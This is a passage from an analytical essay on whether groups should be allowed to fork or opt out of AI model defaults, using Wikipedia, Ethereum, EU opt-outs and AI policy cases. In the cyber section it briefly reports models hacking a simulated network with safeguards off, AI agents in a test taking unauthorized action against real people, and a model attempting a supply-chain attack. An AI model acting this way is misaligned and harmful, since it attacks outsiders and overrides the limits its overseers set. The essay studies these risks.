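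Users can sometimes detect a hidden change together. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to interventions in the model's behavior, including switching models mid-conversation. But OpenAI had announced the switching system, and the protesters already had a hashtag for comparing experiences.

Personalization also removes some complaints by giving people what they want. A developer that sees fewer complaints can't tell from the number alone how many users it has satisfied and how many it has isolated. It could learn more by offering a few named, published defaults, as OpenAI suggested after its survey. Two strangers who had both chosen a Catholic default would know they were using the same one, and if its answers changed, they could compare them and complain together.

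## What happened where forks and opt-outs stood in for vetoes?

The people who wanted GPT-4o back could complain together, but they couldn't take the model with them. In 2002, the volunteers who wrote the Spanish Wikipedia left when they heard that it might carry advertising. They had no vote on how the project raised money, but its license let anyone copy the encyclopedia, so they could take it with them.

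### The encyclopedia that left over advertising

In February 2002, Wikipedia was about a year old and ran on servers owned by Bomis, co-founder Jimmy Wales's company. That month the other co-founder, Larry Sanger, wrote that Bomis might start selling ads on Wikipedia within months and that the money could pay for his job. The fullest first-hand account of what followed is *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011), in which Nathaniel Tkacz, who studied Wikipedia, interviews Edgar Enyedy, the departing editors' unofficial leader.

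Enyedy also objected to Bomis keeping the non-English editions on outdated software and to Wales owning the web addresses, and the Spanish editors resented advice to translate articles from English. About 20 to 25 of these editors worked on the encyclopedia every day, and about 30 more came once or twice a week. By Tkacz's account, the whole community left and the Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year.

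The license allowed the volunteers to take their articles elsewhere, but Bomis had not kept the downloadable copy of the database up to date. The volunteers copied their articles one at a time to a new site, Enciclopedia Libre, which the University of Seville agreed to host. Enyedy spent a week getting a server to work, which he thought was little time compared with the dozens of hours he had spent arguing.

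The dispute over advertising did end, but it is less clear whether the fork was the reason. Enyedy says Wales gave the public promise of no ads that he had asked for, but only after the editors had left. In statements collected in *In the news* (2011), from Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, Wales denied that the fork had provoked any change and said he had never wanted ads. Sanger said the fork might have been the final straw in favor of an ad-free Wikipedia. He had no wish to flatter Enyedy, who had just called him a Big Brother, but he was also quarreling with Wales over which of them had favored advertising. The fork probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

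Enciclopedia Libre did much worse than the cause it was created to support. Within two years the Spanish Wikipedia was larger again, and by 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles to the fork's 45,000. It now has more than two million, while the fork is inactive. New contributors found Wikipedia first. Enyedy told Tkacz that the fork was "merely a form of pressure" and never meant to last. That explanation is convenient, since the project had stopped growing, but it fits his list of demands. The quarrel left Spanish readers with a neglected encyclopedia for a year. If Enyedy is right about the fork's influence, readers in every other language benefited without having done anything.

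### One theft, two blockchains

Ethereum's users split in 2016 over how to respond to a theft. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17 someone used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, into an account where the fund's own rules froze it for several weeks. Many users wanted to change Ethereum's rules to return the investors' money. Others thought that if a majority could rewrite the blockchain's record, it had lost its main advantage over a bank.

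In a poll of coin holders, those who voted held only about a twentieth of all ether, and holders of 87 percent of that share favored the change. The developers of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, added a setting to accept or refuse the new rules and used the poll result to choose its default. On July 20 most of the network adopted the change, but enough objectors kept using the old rules to form a second chain, Ethereum Classic. As Buterin's argument about hard forks implies, people who did nothing stayed with the old rules. Anyone who updated Geth without noticing the setting got the new ones.

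People who left gave up almost nothing at first, since everyone who had held ether before the split now held the same number of coins on both chains. But both chains relied on the same kind of computing work for their security, and Ethereum Classic had far less of it. Someone who controls most of a chain's computing work can rewrite its recent entries and spend the same coins twice. Attackers did this to Ethereum Classic in January 2019 and three times in August 2020, when they could rent enough machines to overpower it. In late 2025, its coins were together worth less than a hundredth of Ethereum's.

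The split settled the original question by giving each side the rule it wanted. It may also have made the winners more cautious. In November 2017 a fault in a popular wallet program locked more than 500,000 ether, and the program's maker, Parity, proposed another rule change to release it. Ethereum's users were divided, Parity said it did not want to split the chain, and the ether stayed locked.

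The dispute also cost outsiders money. For several months after the split, someone could copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other, and exchanges that had not prepared for this lost customers' coins. Exchanges were also the main targets of the later double spending.

### How 220 software forks ended

Two famous forks are a poor guide to how forks usually end. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) looked for every significant fork of a free software project, meaning any fork mentioned in the English Wikipedia. They searched about 1,500 pages, found 235 candidates, and kept 220 after discarding projects that had only changed their name or imitated another program. Their table of outcomes covers 218 of these. The last column below leaves out 44 forks that continued a project its owners had abandoned or were about to abandon, because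 those forks were not attempts to escape a rule.

| Outcome by 2011 | All forks (218) | Without takeovers (174) |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects active | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork active | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original active | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither active | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| Fork merged with the original | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Even without the takeovers, two-thirds of the forks were still going on their own. That figure surely overstates how well forks survive. A fork that died in its first month is unlikely to get a mention on Wikipedia, many of the forks were only a few years old, and a project counted as active if anyone had worked on it since mid-2010. Enciclopedia Libre would have passed that test in 2011. The finding that few forks merge again is more reliable, because people tend to record mergers.

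Technical disagreements were the most common reason for forking, with 60 cases. Another 29 forks came from people who wanted the community to have more say, and 16 from quarrels within the development team, though Robles and González-Barahona found these categories hard to separate. Some of the disputes look avoidable. The developers of Pidgin, a messaging program, refused to let users resize the box they typed in, so some users made a fork, later called Carrier, with a resizable box. The quarrel was about more than the text box, but a setting to resize it would have removed the immediate cause.

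### Denmark's four exemptions

Software developers can fork a project without anyone's consent, but Denmark needed the consent of eleven other governments for its exemptions from the Maastricht Treaty. They agreed because the treaty, which created the European Union and planned its single currency, could take effect only if all twelve members ratified it. Danish voters had rejected it on June 2, 1992, by 50.7 percent to 49.3.

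At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, the twelve member states of the European Community agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defense, union citizenship and parts of the cooperation on justice and policing. Danish voters approved the Maastricht Treaty on those terms in May 1993, with 56.7 percent in favor, and it took effect in November. The exemptions replaced a veto in this case only because Denmark had a veto to give up.

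Denmark has lost more influence than money through its EU opt-outs. It keeps the krone at a nearly fixed rate to the euro, so its central bank usually follows the interest rates of the European Central Bank, where Denmark has no vote. That is partly its own choice, since it could let the krone float. Its opt-out from EU policing rules forced it out of full membership of Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2017, and it now cooperates under a separate agreement with less direct access to Europol's data. Its soldiers had to stay out of EU military missions, so other countries supplied the troops.

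The exemptions ended the crisis over the treaty but didn't settle whether Danes wanted to keep them. Voters rejected the euro in 2000 and a looser justice exemption in 2015. In 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, two-thirds of voters chose to give up the defense exemption, and Denmark joined the common defense policy that July. Denmark could keep that exemption for thirty years because it had become part of the EU's treaties, which the other members can't amend without Denmark's agreement.

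### A tax on other countries' banks

The EU also has a procedure, called enhanced cooperation, that lets at least nine members go ahead with a law the rest don't want. In 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a tax on financial transactions. EU tax laws need unanimity, and Britain, which had a large financial industry, was among the opponents. Eleven states, including Germany and France, asked to go ahead on their own, and the other governments let them in January 2013.

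Britain did not have to adopt the tax, but British banks might still have had to pay it. Under the Commission's detailed proposal of February 2013, a bank in London that traded with a bank in Frankfurt would count as established in Germany. On a €10 million purchase of shares, taxed at 0.1 percent, the London bank would owe the German treasury €10,000. Two banks outside the eleven states would also owe tax if they traded shares issued in one of those states. The proposal reached this far to stop trading from moving elsewhere to avoid the tax. After Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of it moved to London.

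Britain asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the permission the eleven had received. It argued that the tax would reach beyond their borders and that collecting it would impose costs on states that had stayed out. EU law requires states using enhanced cooperation to respect the rights of those that stay out. In April 2014 the court dismissed the case as premature because the permission did not fix how the tax would work, so Britain would have to wait until the tax was adopted to challenge it.

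The eleven states no longer needed Britain's consent, but they still had to agree unanimously on a tax, so each of them held a veto. They argued for years about which trades to tax, and Estonia dropped out. By 2025 they had not adopted a common tax, although France, Italy and Spain had national taxes on some share trades. No court ever ruled on how much of the burden the eleven could have put on outsiders. A church that leaves a shared default to escape other people's vetoes can get stuck in the same way when it has to agree on a new one.

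### An exemption that left the veto in place

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for the next two years, borrowed on the markets and guaranteed by the EU budget. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not want to pay. Under the summit's conclusions, quoted in European Pravda's *EU summit approves exemption for Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia* (2025), guaranteeing the loan would not affect the three countries' financial obligations.

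The agreement still needed three laws, which Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026) describe in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*. A qualified majority of governments could pass two of them, one creating the loan and one governing payments. The third changed the EU's long-term budget so that it could guarantee the loan, and it needed the support of all 27 governments, including the three that had just won an exemption. Agence Europe reported that their leaders had given their approval at the summit.

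On February 23, 2026, Hungary blocked the third law anyway. (An earlier version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing (2026) also named Slovakia.) Hungary objected because Russian oil had stopped flowing through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán made this a theme of his re-election campaign. Other leaders were furious because he had endorsed the loan and secured his exemption two months before (Liboreiro, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, 2026). Orbán lost the election, Ukraine repaired the pipeline, and Hungary let the law pass on April 23. The separate decision to make €45 billion available in 2026 needed approval from only the 24 states taking part (Council of the EU, *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine*, 2026). The first €3 billion went out in June.

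Under the loss model, Hungary's veto would have been worth nearly nothing, since the exemption already spared Hungary the expense that the veto would have protected it from. But the model omits the concessions a veto holder can extract, which were the only value this veto still had. Hungary could use it to press Ukraine about oil because delay did Hungary so little harm. Ukraine, which had no vote, waited two months for the money. The 24 participants took on the interest, which the EU's budget commissioner put at around €3 billion a year from 2028.

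Slovakia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria all wanted to stay out of financing a second loan to Ukraine, of €45 billion for 2027, according to EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, replied that European security is indivisible, and refused to approve the EU's next seven-year budget unless every member helped to finance Ukraine. Bulgaria then agreed to contribute, but not toward weapons, according to Euronews' *After initial reluctance, Bulgaria will join €45 billion Ukraine loan* (2026).

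Merz has a point about exemptions from paying for shared protection. The states that opt out are still protected, and each exit raises the bill for the rest. But his remedy would give reluctant states more to bargain with. A summit ended on November 27 without a deal. 24 governments could approve the Ukraine loan, but its guarantee again needed all 27 (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026). The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, tied his consent to €3.2 billion that he says his country would lose under the next budget. The leaders plan to try again on December 17 and 18 (ABC News, *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall*, 2026).

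### What a group with its own AI model would face

Enyedy's volunteers had the right to copy Wikipedia but hardly any practical means of doing it. A group can easily copy an open-weight model by downloading it. But most developers of such models don't publish the text they trained them on, so the group can alter its copy but can't rebuild it. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is an exception because its developers publish their methods. Most people live with the defaults of closed models such as ChatGPT, which nobody outside the company may copy.

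A fork of a model should also need fewer people than the forks in these cases did, because a chatbot doesn't depend on its users the way an encyclopedia depends on new writers to grow. But a model is harder to maintain. The makers of a software fork can often copy a single fix from the original project without taking its other changes, while the makers of a retrained model usually can't. A congregation's model may therefore end up much as Enciclopedia Libre did, still available for years after most of its users have returned to the bigger project.

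A small group's departure also would not frighten a developer the way the Spanish editors' departure may have frightened Wales. The editors wrote the product, so it stopped improving when they left. Their nearest equivalent would be a developer's own researchers, or outside programmers whose work an open project depends on.

The biggest difference from the European cases is who can enforce a promise. Denmark's partners can't withdraw its exemptions, and Britain could go to court, even though it went too early. A school that gets an exemption from an AI company has the rights its contract gives it, for as long as the contract runs. It could ask for a fixed term, notice before any change, and damages if the company breaks the contract. An individual user accepts terms that the company wrote and can usually change.

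AI companies have not given communities a formal veto over defaults, so no community can yet do what Orbán did. That could change if a developer required a council of religious and cultural groups to agree unanimously to changes in the shared default, while letting some of those groups use their own. A group with its own default would lose little by blocking changes to the shared one, and could demand something unrelated in return for its consent, such as a cheaper contract. Enhanced cooperation prevents this for ordinary decisions by letting only the participating states vote. The Ukraine loan stalled because one necessary step fell outside that procedure, so a developer that copied the arrangement would have to check whether exempted groups could still block any later step.

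## Which rules fail if some people may opt out?

A congregation that runs its own model still shares a country with people who use other models, some of whom will teach its children, hire its members and vote on its taxes. Hirschman described this problem in 1970 with the example of a parent who moves a child from a public school to a private one. The parent is no longer a customer of the public school, but the family will still live among its graduates. In Hirschman's terms, people can stop producing a public good, or a public evil such as a reckless foreign policy, but they can't stop consuming it.

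A family that chooses a private school gets different lessons for its child but still lives with the effects of how other children are taught. The historian of education David Labaree (2021) overstates this limit in *No Exit* when he calls exit from public education "functionally impossible". He hopes that parents who understand this will stay and complain instead. Forking an AI model is limited in the same way. It changes what the fork's own users read, but they are still exposed to what everyone else does with other models.

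Hirschman also noticed that leaving can make a public evil worse for the person who leaves. An official who opposes a war may stay in the government because he expects it to behave even worse without him, and he will suffer the results whether he stays or resigns. The worse the policy gets, the more dangerous resigning seems. Hirschman knew that this reasoning could also excuse people who only wanted to keep their jobs.

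The fourth premise of the argument for exit is that the effects of a choice fall on the people who make it. How badly this premise fails depends on whom a rule protects. Rules against helping with weapons or serious cyberattacks protect everyone from a rare disaster that a single exception can cause. Rules against sexual images of real people protect one identifiable person at a time. Rules about labeling AI-made political ads protect an audience of millions, most of whom lose very little from any one ad.

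### One exception can be enough

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. AISI had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newest models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute had spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. One run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

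A real company would probably be harder to break into than the simulated network, which nobody was defending during the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so members of the public could not have repeated the test, though a group exempt from those safeguards could have.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities "Critical", the level at which a model could do the most damage, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

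Suppose a developer exempts some groups from its rule against helping with such attacks, and each group has a small chance p of causing a serious one in a given year. A member might do it, or a thief who steals the group's login. If the groups are independent of one another, the chance of at least one attack from n groups is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of exempt groups | Chance of an attack if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of an attack if p is 1 in 10,000 |
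|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Each group's exemption adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, so a developer that judged every request separately might grant them all, and the risks would add up. This doesn't happen with exemptions from a default on marriage, because the thousandth congregation to opt out adds nothing to the risk created by the first.

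In practice, the groups would not be independent or alike. If one stolen password opened all the exempt accounts, an attack would be less likely than the table shows but could do far more damage. A single careless group can also add more risk than all the careful ones combined. If 99 groups each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an attack and the hundredth has a 1-in-10 chance, nearly all of the total risk of about 10 percent comes from the hundredth.

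*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, argues that good intentions don't solve this. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, the person who most underestimates the risk decides for everyone. If 20 groups each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous tool safe to share, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will share it. The paper suggests that people in this position should defer to what the whole group would decide. A power to block therefore makes sense for these rules, but it should belong to the people an exemption would harm.

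A developer of closed models can enforce such a rule only on its own models. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its developer must decide before publication which abilities are too dangerous to release. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this doesn't show whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since. If they do, and the gap stays the same, anyone could have the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. A closed developer's rule would then have given defenders a few months to find and fix flaws with the same models.

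### The people in the pictures

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could reply to a photo of a real person and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, undress them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes users doing this with ordinary photos of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample of Grok's images, so "at least" is too confident. But even if the estimate were double the true number, Grok would have produced more than 10,000.

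No setting could have protected the people in the photos. A woman who had never used Grok was as exposed as its most frequent user, and switching to another provider would not have helped her.

X first responded by limiting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Charging a price deters casual users and leaves a payment record, but it doesn't protect a woman whose harasser has a subscription. Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok altogether that weekend.

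On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the block applied only where such images are illegal. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), cited reports that the next morning users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Even a perfect block would depend on where the user is. Someone in a country without such a law could still make one of these images of a woman in Manchester, and her colleagues could still see it.

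Regulators opened investigations fairly quickly. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on January 26 and Britain's data protection regulator on February 3. California's Department of Justice was also investigating, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but its cases typically take months, and it was still publishing updates on this one in October.

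Ofcom also had to explain a gap in its powers. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other and what they find through search engines. Those parts of the act don't apply if a user makes an image with the standalone Grok app and doesn't show it to anyone. Services that publish pornography have to check users' ages, but age checks don't help the person in the picture. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone app for creating illegal images. Under the act, as in the argument for exit, what passes between a user and a chatbot is mostly the user's own affair.

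Lawmakers have since stopped treating it that way. On February 6, 2026, it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced its Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. She has a point about enforcement, since the new ban will also do little if nobody enforces it.

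The British offense makes an exception only when the person in the picture consents. A model could have a setting that allows sexual images of an adult who has agreed to them, if it could verify her agreement. Users cannot opt out of the rule on her behalf, however many want to.

### Reputations and job applications

Private use matters less for defamation, because a false accusation damages someone only if another person believes it. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, a made-up story that the radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim. The warnings would not have protected Walters if Riehl had published the claim.

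A novelist could therefore have a setting that lets an assistant invent scandals about real politicians, provided she remains responsible for what she publishes. This works as long as the user reads the text before anyone else does. An assistant that sends email or posts online by itself removes that check. OpenAI now lets users waive its rule on side effects such as unwanted emails, even though the people who receive the emails have not agreed to the waiver.

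Job applicants are in a weaker position because the model's judgment can harm them without anyone publishing it. The employer chooses the model and its settings, and may never learn which good candidates it rejected. In one American case, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's systems, and that its screening tools discriminated against him for reasons including his age. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

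One remedy is to let the applicant opt out too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents or a contract makes the processing necessary, but even then she can usually ask for a human to intervene. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

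New York City gives applicants less. Employers there must commission a bias audit of an automated hiring tool and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Even a generous right of this kind works only if applicants know about it and dare to use it. Someone who badly needs the job may worry that asking for a human reviewer will delay her application or make her look difficult. Most applicants will probably stay with the default, as ChatGPT users and hospital staff did.

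Hiring is also a competition, which limits what one applicant can achieve by opting out. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, one asks for human review, and the model picks the 20 it scores highest from the others. The applicant who opted out still has to compete with those 20. If the model underrates older candidates, it still affects which rivals she faces and which other older applicants are rejected. A ban on age discrimination protects all the older applicants, including those who have never heard of the model, because the employer can't opt out of the ban.

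### Ads that reach every voter

American campaigns used AI widely in the November 2026 midterm elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That multiple implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, a base so small that the $187 million total is more informative. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

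Some of these ads only used AI in place of stock footage, which hardly matters to a voter. Others showed things that never happened, such as a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

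A voter who tells her assistant to be scrupulously accurate, uses a fork, or stops using AI will still see the same ads. Even if she recognizes every fake, other voters may be fooled, and their votes will help decide who governs her. Personalized assistants may have a similar effect more slowly, by giving voters different political information.

A labeling rule that campaigns may ignore can make unlabeled AI videos more believable. Suppose 300 of 1,000 political videos use AI, and campaigns label 30 percent of those, or 90. Of the 910 videos without a label, 210 still use AI, which is 23 percent. Voters who take a missing label as a sign that a video is real will find those 210 more believable than if no videos were labeled. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the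 false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate.

Putting the rule in one company's model would not help much, since a campaign that can't make its ad with ChatGPT can use an open-weight model. A rule for the platforms and broadcasters that show the ads would be harder to avoid. The EU has taken this approach to scams. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent ads, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, among other measures, and if it confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide revenue. The case concerns fraud and Meta can still contest it, but the same sort of check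 could catch an undisclosed political fake whichever model produced it.

US law leaves less room for such rules. Broadcasters may not censor ads that candidates themselves buy, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. A duty to label is easier to defend than a ban because the campaign may still say what it likes. The duty should apply only to realistic material, since a video showing a candidate as a vampire deceives nobody.

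### Exemptions for people who pass a check

Some people have good reasons to want to opt out of a safety rule. A hospital's security team needs to attack its own network before criminals do, and vaccine researchers ask questions that a chatbot would flag as dangerous. To accommodate such users, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

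In terms of the probability example, screening lowers both the number of exempt groups and the average danger each one poses. How much this achieves depends on the quality of the screening. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply, five of which would misuse the model. The developer detects 90 percent of the dangerous applicants and wrongly turns away 5 percent of the others. About 50 honest organizations lose out, and there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one dangerous applicant gets in:

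1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

That is much better than admitting all five, but not enough by itself. The developer also has to watch what approved users do and cut off those who abuse the exemption. It can do this because Mythos stays on machines that Anthropic controls or supervises. The developer can't revoke a fork, which makes forking the best kind of exit for a congregation that wants a secure way out of a default on marriage. It is the worst kind of exit from a rule on cyberattacks, because everyone else needs the developer to be able to revoke that exemption.

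Screening also checks the user, not the model. AISI would pass any sensible check, yet in 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. So an exempt user with excellent intentions can still endanger outsiders if it doesn't contain the model securely.

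The checks will also favor organizations with respectable credentials. An independent researcher who finds flaws in her spare time may be as careful as a large security firm, but she has less evidence of it to show Anthropic. Like the parish of eighty people, she has little influence over the developer. A right to appeal, or a sponsor who vouches for her, would help her more than another setting.

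### Making forkers pay for the damage

The law could let a group change a model but make it pay for any harm to others, instead of forbidding the change. A group that expects to pay should avoid forks whose expected harm is greater than their benefit, and nobody has to decide in advance which forks to allow. This suits cases like Mobley's fairly well. The employer can be found and has money to pay damages, and an applicant who suspects discrimination can sue, although she may have trouble proving what the model did.

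Liability does much less to prevent disasters. Suppose a small group with $50,000 in assets wants to publish a fork that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $100,000. But the group can never pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $50,000 = $50

It will go ahead if the fork is worth more than $50 to its members. The legal scholar Steven Shavell made this argument in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation. He said regulation tends to be better when those who cause the harm can't pay for it, or when victims can't easily find them and sue. Both conditions are likely with an anonymous fork that thousands of strangers have copied. A law could require insurance, as most countries do for drivers, but an insurer can't collect premiums from people it can't identify.

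The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a version of this to products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then offers it to others takes on the maker's liability. A company such as Gloo could therefore owe compensation if a defect in its modified model injured a European customer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a parish that gave its fork away would probably owe nothing under it.

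That exemption protects volunteers, and it seems right for a chatbot that gives advice on prayer. But it depends on whether the maker earns money, which is weak evidence of how many people the fork could hurt. The directive also doesn't cover damage to reputation or discrimination in hiring, so Walters and Mobley would have to rely on other laws.

### If nearly every choice affects others

An opponent of exit could object that the fourth premise is never true. Advice on marriage affects spouses and children, and a fork that teaches contempt for unbelievers affects its users' neighbors. The spillover s in the loss model would then be above zero for every rule, and every group would have some claim to a veto over everyone else's settings.

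John Stuart Mill faced the same objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He admitted that no one is entirely isolated and that a person who ruins himself hurts those close to him. But he thought society should step in only when someone breaks a definite duty to another person or puts others at definite risk of harm. For example, he wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He thought society could bear the remaining, more diffuse effects for the sake of freedom.

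OpenAI applies something like this to its models. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI wants the model to write it without demanding an ethical justification. Tobacco kills a great many people, but the plan harms them only if investors, regulators, shops and smokers all make further decisions, and the law can intervene at each step. By contrast, when Grok makes an image that undresses a woman, the harm is done as soon as the image exists or reaches its first viewer.

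In the case of the dying father, the son or daughter with legal authority to decide for him can ask a Catholic assistant for Catholic advice, but still has a duty to follow the father's known wishes, whatever the assistant recommends. A hard rule against religious advice in such cases would restrict many users to enforce a duty that doctors and courts can enforce directly. It would be reasonable, though, for every assistant to ask what the father wanted.

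Offense should be treated separately from injury, because people can feel it just as strongly. A useful test is whether the loss would remain if the affected person had no opinion about what others should do. A rejected applicant still doesn't get the job, whatever she thinks of AI, and a hospital whose computers stop working can't treat its patients. The congregation's distress at AI giving secular advice to strangers would disappear if its members stopped disapproving of it.

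In *Offense to Others* (1985), the philosopher Joel Feinberg weighed how intense and lasting an offense is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct that causes it. He was much less willing to restrict conduct that offends people only because they know it happens. Other people can easily avoid a private conversation with a chatbot. An obscene AI-made video on a screen in a train station is harder to avoid, so a city may have good reason to keep it off the screen while leaving people free to watch it at home.

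Vaccination is harder to classify, because a few exemptions do little damage and many do a lot. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others on average in a population with no immunity. To stop the disease from spreading, a share of at least

1 − 1/R

must be immune, where R is that number. This works out at 92 to 94 percent. In the 2024–25 school year, 3.6 percent of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, which by itself would leave enough children immune. But exemptions cluster. In Gaines County, Texas, where nearly 18 percent of kindergartners had one, an outbreak began in early 2025 that spread to more than 750 people in the state and killed two children.

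A community that sets its assistant to advise against vaccines would probably produce clusters of the same kind, because its members live near one another and their children share classrooms. The national average would then be a poor measure of the danger. A school can still refuse to admit unvaccinated children, so the assistant's advice doesn't have to be the final safeguard. But if the state lets parents opt out of that requirement too, nothing else protects a baby too young for the vaccine.

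## Does separate tuning divide what people know in common?

If each group's assistant tells it something different about vaccines, elections or the climate, the loss to the country is harder to see than clusters of unvaccinated children, which eventually show up in hospital records. Neighbors who disagree about a school budget can still argue usefully if they agree on what the school spends. If their assistants give them different figures, each may conclude that the other is lying, and the dispute will also affect neighbors who never use AI.

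Today's leading models vary less than their users do, so the loss of common knowledge is mostly a future risk. Competing models could grow more different as each learns from its own users, or a single model could answer each user according to their politics.

### How audiences could pull models apart

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could make models diverge without anyone intending it. People with different politics choose different models, each model learns from the feedback of the people who chose it, and the resulting differences influence who chooses it next.

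The evidence for the first link comes from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. Seventy-one percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The rate was about 77 percent when people saw brand names and 65 percent when they didn't, so brand loyalty explains only part of this tendency. Many participants may have thought that model's answers were better.

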